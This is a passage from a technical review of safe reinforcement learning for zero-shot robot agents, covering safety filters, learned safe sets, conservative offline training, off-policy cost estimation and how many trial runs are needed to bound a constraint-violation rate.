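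The third option is to train the agent with the filter in place, so that the theorem applies. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) does this for a goal-conditioned policy. A separate safety policy is first trained in simulation. While the goal-conditioned policy learns, a switch hands control to the safety policy whenever the estimated risk is too high. Separate thresholds for handing over and returning control can prevent rapid switching. The method was tested on a balancing cart and a drone, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent learned to reach a large share of the goals with very few mistakes.

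The same idea would work for an FB agent if the designer knew X in advance. An exact FB agent trained in the filtered environment would have an optimal policy there for every reward a user might choose later. By the theorem of Oh and colleagues, each of these policies would also be optimal among safe policies. But a different forbidden region would change the filtered environment, and F's predictions of the future would again be wrong.

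### When the region is new

Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the environment and the forbidden set stay the same. If a user specifies a new forbidden set at test time, the filter needs a new safe set.

Recomputing the safe set is quick for a small grid world. For the simple car with three state variables, Wang and Zhang's method took 46 seconds to learn a safe set from recorded data, while an alternative method took 50 minutes. For a walking robot, Shirwatkar and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable and note that it would have to be repeated whenever the scene changed.

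Preparing a safe set for each possible region in advance wouldn't solve this. Suppose a robot is moving too fast to stop before X but can still swerve left. If a second forbidden region is on the left, the robot can avoid either region but not both. Its state is in each region's safe set, but not in the safe set for the two regions together.

Rollout-based checking adapts more easily. If the fallback policy brings the robot to a stop, the user only has to add X to the map that the simulator uses to detect violations. The filter needs no new training, but it will be stricter than necessary because it doesn't check whether the robot could swerve instead.

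Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, use geometry instead. Their safety layer, ATACOM, works with robot foundation models, which are large pretrained policies that follow instructions in words. It covers the robot's arm with imaginary spheres and encloses each obstacle in a box. It then reshapes each movement to keep every sphere outside every box:

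safe action = drift correction + error correction + B(s) × proposed action.

B(s) is a matrix that keeps the part of the movement along the boundary. It is unrelated to the B of an FB agent. The drift correction accounts for how the system moves by itself, and the error correction moves the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over the boundary. Adding an obstacle only requires adding a box, and the layer runs at 60 Hz even when the model outputs actions at 15 Hz.

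The guarantee requires a model of how the robot responds to commands and, for each constraint, a formula with a continuous gradient. In the experiments, Tölle and colleagues located the objects with several depth cameras but drew the boxes themselves, and the proof does not account for errors in those boxes.

In tests on a real robot arm that picked up fruit, balls and other objects, the foundation model often hit the table or knocked over obstacles when it ran without the layer. With the layer, all its movements were safe and its average success rate was similar. It succeeded less often on the hardest task, but more often on the easiest one because it no longer hit the table while grasping. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average, compared with 23 without the layer. In a simulated air hockey game, a second foundation model kept breaking the safety limits even though its training examples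 were safe. With the layer, it had no violations and scored about as often.

In these tasks, the robot could usually avoid a collision with a small correction. The layer would also let a robot slide along the edge of X when it approached at an angle. At 45 degrees, 71% of its speed is parallel to the edge. A robot that walked straight at a flat edge would have no movement left and would stall, as it does with a simple shield.

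*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) trains a filter that takes the constraint as an input. The user provides an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter uses a compressed representation of images to measure how similar the robot's situation is to the one shown. During training, any image the system has seen can serve as the constraint. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter adapted to new constraint images without losing performance.

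This approach is the closest match to a zero-shot agent, since both the task and the constraint can be specified after training. But an image describes a region less precisely than a floor plan. Two similar corridors might have similar representations, and the filter would then forbid both or neither. The filter is also a trained network, so its safe set is an estimate.

### How reliable learned filters are

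A verified filter comes with a proof that it is safe if its model of the world is correct. A learned filter estimates the model, the safe set or both from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by learning a model from data, tracking the model's uncertainty, and computing a shield that is safe on the real system with high confidence. The shield becomes less restrictive as the model improves. The paper notes that other shields built on learned models generally have no guarantee that holds for a finite amount of data.

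The reachability filter of Nakamura and colleagues learns everything from camera images. A world model compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how these numbers will change after each action. A classifier learns which of these compressed states count as failures. A third network learns the safety value V from imagined runs. In one recorded run, the filter predicted at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, and they finished falling at step 28.

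Nakamura and colleagues compared this filter with an exact calculation on a simple car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They started the car in 250 states from which it could avoid a crash. The learned fallback policy kept the car safe for 240 of these starting states, and a policy that had learned from the car's exact position did so for 246. In another test, the training data contained no right turns, and the filter treated every state that required one as unsafe.

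A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. For a poorly trained policy, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 64%, but sweets still spilled in about a quarter of the runs. Nakamura and colleagues write that the filter offers assurance only with respect to its training data.

Wang and Zhang learn the sets Kₖ directly from recorded steps. In each round, a network learns to recognise the states from which the recorded actions led into the previous set. On their simple car, the learned set overlapped the exact one by 99.3%, and the filter accepted 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe. Those mistakes matter more if they lie near the edge of the safe set, because a frozen agent that keeps pushing towards X spends much of its time there.

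The learned set provably contains no unsafe states if the environment is deterministic, the sets and actions meet the earlier technical conditions, and the network never overestimates the share of safe continuations by its acceptance threshold or more. The last condition is hard to confirm because nobody knows the true shares.

Wang and Zhang then added the filter to a policy that imitates low-cost recorded runs. On 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, the average cost was 3% to 4% of the limit. Without the filter, the policy earned more reward on the robot tasks but its cost was close to the limit. The filter isn't a complete shield, because when it rejects an action, it picks whichever of that action and nine similar ones has the lowest predicted cost, without checking that the chosen action is safe.

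Fontanari and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that a given policy will reach a target set without first entering a forbidden state. The network is trained to output 1 for states in the target set, 0 for forbidden states, and its own estimate for the next state everywhere else. The target set is essential because a network they trained on failures alone classified every state as unsafe.

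The filter used this estimate to protect a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The main policy was fast but had trained without disturbances, and a more cautious policy served as the backup. The filter switched to the backup whenever the estimated probability of success after the next step fell below 99%. The table shows how many of 100 attempts to move forward 6 metres without falling succeeded, averaged over 11 repetitions.

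| Largest disturbance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| 0.15 m/s | 90.8 | 97.2 |
| 0.20 m/s | 83.1 | 91.0 |

The filter was trained with disturbances of up to 0.15 m/s. At that level it prevented more than two thirds of the falls, but the success rate was still below the 99% one might expect from the threshold. Fontanari and colleagues attribute the gap to the fast policy, which takes the robot into states rare in the filter's training data.

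Even a perfect estimate might not have been enough, because the 99% threshold applies to each switch, not to the whole run. If the backup policy returns the robot to a safer state, the fast policy can take over and use up the safety margin again. Each time this happens, the robot runs another risk of up to about 1%.

Training this filter took more than eight hours, and its estimates apply to one backup policy and one set of forbidden states. A new forbidden region would require retraining the filter on new targets.

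## Checking a constraint before deployment

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections hold for exact values, but a pretrained agent has only estimates, learned from data collected before the constraint existed. A small d makes these estimates less precise, and gaps in the data can make them meaningless. A user therefore needs to test the policy before relying on it to satisfy a constraint.

### Data that miss X or the way around it

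If none of the stored states lie in X, then C is 0 in all of them. The cost vector z_C is an average over those states, so it is exactly zero, and so is the estimated cost of every policy, including route A. The user could compute B at points inside X instead, but the network would be extrapolating, and F would have learned nothing about which actions lead there.

This gap is likely in practice, because people who record robot data usually keep the robot away from stairwells. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) notes that existing datasets usually come from controllers that were not trying to explore, and that sending an agent to explore can be dangerous. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes real-world datasets as small and homogeneous.

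A missing detour causes a different error. If the data contain many walks through X and none around it, the agent has to estimate the values of the actions along route B without data. These estimates tend to be too high because each of F's training targets uses the action π_z would take next, which is the one with the highest estimated value. If F overestimates the value of an action that is missing from the data, π_z picks it, the error spreads to earlier states, and no recorded step corrects it. With a penalised reward R − λC, the agent may overestimate an action's value because it underestimates the action's cost.

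Jeen and colleagues show this in a maze by deleting every recorded step that moved left. The remaining steps were enough to reach either of two goals, but the FB agent overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither. Its value estimates also rose as the datasets got smaller or less varied, even though its actual returns were low.

### Conservative training

Jeen and colleagues tried two repairs that change pretraining. For every task vector z, VC-FB lowers the estimated value F(s,a,z)ᵀz of actions that are missing from the data. MC-FB instead lowers the predicted visits F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′) after such actions. With only 100,000 recorded steps, FB averaged 99 across 17 simulated tasks, compared with 136 for MC-FB and 148 for VC-FB. With the full datasets, the scores were much closer, at 256 for FB, 271 for MC-FB and 267 for VC-FB. On narrower data, FB reached only 10% of the score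 of a conservative agent trained for the task, while MC-FB reached about 56% and VC-FB about 68%.

Another symptom, reported in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, is that many of the visits FB and MC-FB predicted on simulated walking tasks were negative. An amount of time can't be negative, and a cost estimated from these predictions could be negative too. The paper's method, BREEZE, learns values only from recorded actions. Its policy is a generative model that imitates those actions, giving more weight to the better ones. BREEZE also uses larger, attention-based networks for F and B.

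The table gives scores after training on 100,000 steps. RND and PROTO are the exploration algorithms that collected the data.

| | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, RND | 264 | 350 | 287 | 525 |
| Four-legged robot, RND | 176 | 233 | 123 | 474 |
| Robot arm, RND | 7 | 9 | 13 | 36 |
| Four-legged robot, PROTO | 198 | 106 | 240 | 181 |

BREEZE had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and dataset. But neither paper tested its repairs on a cost, and a repair that works for rewards can backfire for costs. MC-FB treats an unfamiliar action as probably leading nowhere, which is cautious if all rewards are positive, as Jeen and colleagues assume. With a cost, this makes an unfamiliar action look harmless. If every familiar action has a penalised value of −0.2, an unfamiliar one with a value near 0 looks like the best choice. VC-FB avoids this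 particular mistake because it lowers the penalised value itself. BREEZE stays close to the recorded actions, so if every recorded walk crosses X, its policy will cross X too.

Methods that train on recorded data with a known cost instead err toward treating actions as unsafe. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions so that they count as unsafe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also lowers the estimated reward of such actions. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost estimators and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

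A designer could adapt the last idea to FB by training several copies of F. Bagatella and colleagues already train two and average them. Suppose three copies give estimates of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11 for a policy's cost, and the limit is 0.1. The average, 0.07, is within the limit, but adding two standard deviations raises it to 0.13. Adding this margin helps only when the estimates differ. If the data contain no states in X, z_C is zero, so every copy gives a cost of zero.

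### Estimating the cost from recorded data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from data that another policy collected. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its discounted time that the new policy π spends on a state-action pair, and d^β(s,a) the share of the data on that pair. The method weights each recorded step by

w(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^β(s,a),

and estimates the expected discounted cost as

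V_c^π = 1/(1−γ) × the average of w(s,a)c(s,a) over the data.

Route A spends 8.1% of its discounted time in X. If 2% of the recorded steps are in X, each of them gets a weight of 4.05. The average of w·c is then 0.02 × 4.05 = 0.081, and dividing by 0.1 gives the correct cost of 0.81.

The difficulty is finding the weights. Earlier methods solve a separate optimisation problem for every policy. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, point out that a successor measure already contains them. Starting from s₀ and a₀, F(s₀,a₀,z)ᵀB(s,a) estimates how much time π_z will spend on a pair relative to how common that pair is in the data. Averaging over starting points gives

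w(s,a) ≈ (1−γ) E[F(s₀,a₀,z)]ᵀB(s,a).

The user can compute this estimate for any z without training. However, it isn't an independent check on the cost, because substituting these weights into the estimator gives E[F(s₀,a₀,z)]ᵀE[c(s,a)B(s,a)], which is Fᵀz_C again. Any error in F or B affects both calculations equally.

Asadulaev and colleagues use the weights for a different purpose, which is to search for a better z by gradient ascent on the estimated reward. Their search raised the average score on 16 simulated tasks from 592.5 to 627.2 without any new experience. To keep it stable, they make all weights positive, rescale them to average 1 and cap them at 50 or 100. They tested this only on rewards, and two of the adjustments could distort a cost:

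- The cap can hide a violation. If one recorded step in 10,000 is in X, the correct weight for route A there is 810. Capping it at 100 lowers the estimated cost from 0.81 to 0.1, which would just meet the limit.
- The function that makes weights positive turns a weight of 0 into 0.69 before rescaling. If 1% of the data are in X and the other weights are about equal, a robot that never enters X gets an estimated cost of about 0.05.

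Asadulaev and colleagues set the weight to zero where there are no data. This keeps the search within the region the data cover, but an unvisited X then adds nothing to the estimated cost. The user should therefore count the recorded steps in X before trusting such an estimate.

Another approach weights whole runs instead of single steps. The weight of a run is the product, over its steps, of the probability that π takes the recorded action divided by the probability that the data-collecting policy took it. The resulting estimate is unbiased if those probabilities are correct and every action π might take could appear in the data. But this approach needs a lot of data. If the data-collecting policy chose uniformly at random among four directions, on average only one run in 65,536 would match a particular eight-step route.

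### A test that can return no policy

An estimate below the limit may just be lucky. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, design algorithms that have at most a chosen probability δ of returning a solution that breaks a constraint. Their basic recipe has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
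3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is below the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The third step can use Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent runs each cost between 0 and c_max, then with probability at least 1−δ the expected cost is at most

average cost + c_max × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose the robot takes route B 300 times, no run can cost more than 1, and δ is 5%. The average cost will be around 0.066 and the second term is 0.071, so the test rejects route B under a limit of 0.1, even though the route complies. The bound typically falls below the limit after about 1,300 runs. If a run could cost up to 10, it would take about 130,000.

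Thomas and colleagues also allow approximate bounds, such as one based on Student's t-test, which uses the spread of the measured costs instead of the worst possible cost. After 300 runs this bound is about 0.085, so route B passes. The approximation is dangerous when violations are rare and severe. A policy that enters X on 2% of runs and then stays there has an expected cost of about 0.16, but it has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without entering X. If that happens, every measured cost is zero, so the spread and the bound are also zero.

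In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, Thomas and colleagues used recorded days of treatment to choose new insulin doses that would not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often returned treatments that did, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. An algorithm that tested treatments against this condition before returning them never returned a treatment that violated it in 200 trials, and it could find better treatments after three to six months of data. They argue that even a very large penalty weight can't replace such a test, because a policy may have no violations in a small dataset and many in later use.

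The guarantee requires that returning no solution is acceptable. For example, a doctor can continue the existing treatment, and a robot that hasn't set off can stay where it is. The 95% means that the test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that breaks the limit, but it doesn't mean that a policy that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

### How many trial runs are enough

The most direct evidence comes from running the policy. If it enters X with probability p on each run, the probability of n independent runs without a violation is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest violation rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

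| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If each run takes a minute, including the time to reset the robot, 300 runs take five hours and 30,000 take three weeks without a break. A bound of 1% per run still allows a 63% chance of entering X at least once in 100 runs. Sootla and colleagues reported no violations on the swing-up pendulum, but 100 runs of a policy without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 3%.

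The test rejects many policies that meet the limit. A policy that enters X on 0.5% of runs satisfies a limit of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. Allowing one violation requires 473 runs for the same bound. The user has to choose the number of runs and the permitted violations in advance, because extending the test after each failure until it passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

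The runs must also be independent and resemble later use. Three hundred crossings of a dry floor don't show how the robot will behave on a wet one. A simulator can produce 30,000 runs quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated robot. If the simulator leaves out the slippery spot on route B, the robot will pass in simulation and then enter X on one real run in ten. In hardware tests, the user can mark X with tape on a safe floor so that violations do no harm.

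### Why the best of 1,024 candidates looks too good

The search that Bagatella and colleagues run over 1,024 task vectors tends to pick policies whose cost is underestimated. The selected policy's estimated cost is therefore too low on average, even if each estimate is unbiased before the selection.

Suppose all 1,024 policies have a true cost of 0.15, so none meets a limit of 0.1, and each cost estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.025. About 23 of the policies will then appear to meet the limit, and the lowest estimate will be around 0.07. Searching more policies like these will tend to produce a lower minimum estimate without finding a safer policy. When the search maximises a penalised reward, a large λ makes this worse because it magnifies errors in the cost estimates.

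Gradient ascent on z carries the same risk. Asadulaev and colleagues found that 100 steps of their search worked better than 200 and attributed this to over-optimisation, though the difference was only 0.4%. The main scores for BREEZE and its competitors are probably inflated in the same way as RADT's, because each is the best score that the method reached during pretraining.

A confidence bound with error rate δ is unreliable if the user applies it to the same data used to select the policy. Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of returning an unsafe policy can then reach δ times the number of candidates, capped at 1. With δ = 5% and 1,024 candidates, that probability can reach 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

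A held-out test avoids selection bias. The user selects one policy with the first part of the data and tests only that policy on the second. Since the second part had no influence on the choice, the errors that made the selected policy look good don't carry over. If its true cost is 0.15, the new estimate will be around 0.15, not 0.07.

For a pretrained agent, the held-out data must also be excluded from pretraining, because F, B and the policies all depend on the pretraining data. Even then, a bound computed from reweighted data accounts only for sampling error. If F and B give the wrong weights, more held-out data will make the estimate more precise but won't correct it. Fresh trial runs need no weights, so they are the safer choice when they are feasible.

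If the selected policy fails, testing the runner-up on the same held-out data starts the selection again. The user can plan for this by dividing δ by the number of policies that might be tested. If that is all 1,024 candidates, each gets a δ of about 0.005% and would need 988 runs without a violation, instead of 300, to bound the violation rate at 1%.

### A new region or goal

A test result applies to one policy, one cost and one set of conditions. If the user changes the goal, z_R changes, and the robot follows a different policy through different places. The earlier runs are no evidence of how often the new policy will enter X.

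If the user changes the region but keeps the policy, they can compare the paths recorded in old runs with the new outline of X, provided that those paths didn't influence where the outline was drawn. Usually, though, a new region also changes z_R − λz_C and therefore the policy, so the user needs new runs. A verified filter avoids testing each policy separately, but a new region requires a new safe set.

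These tests take away much of the convenience of a zero-shot agent. The agent can produce a policy for a new task in a moment, but showing that the policy stays out of X on 99% of runs takes at least 300 runs for each combination of goal and region. An option that needs fewer runs overall is to draw 300 combinations at random and run each one once. If there are no violations, the average violation rate over tasks drawn the same way is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The robot could still enter X every time on some particular task.
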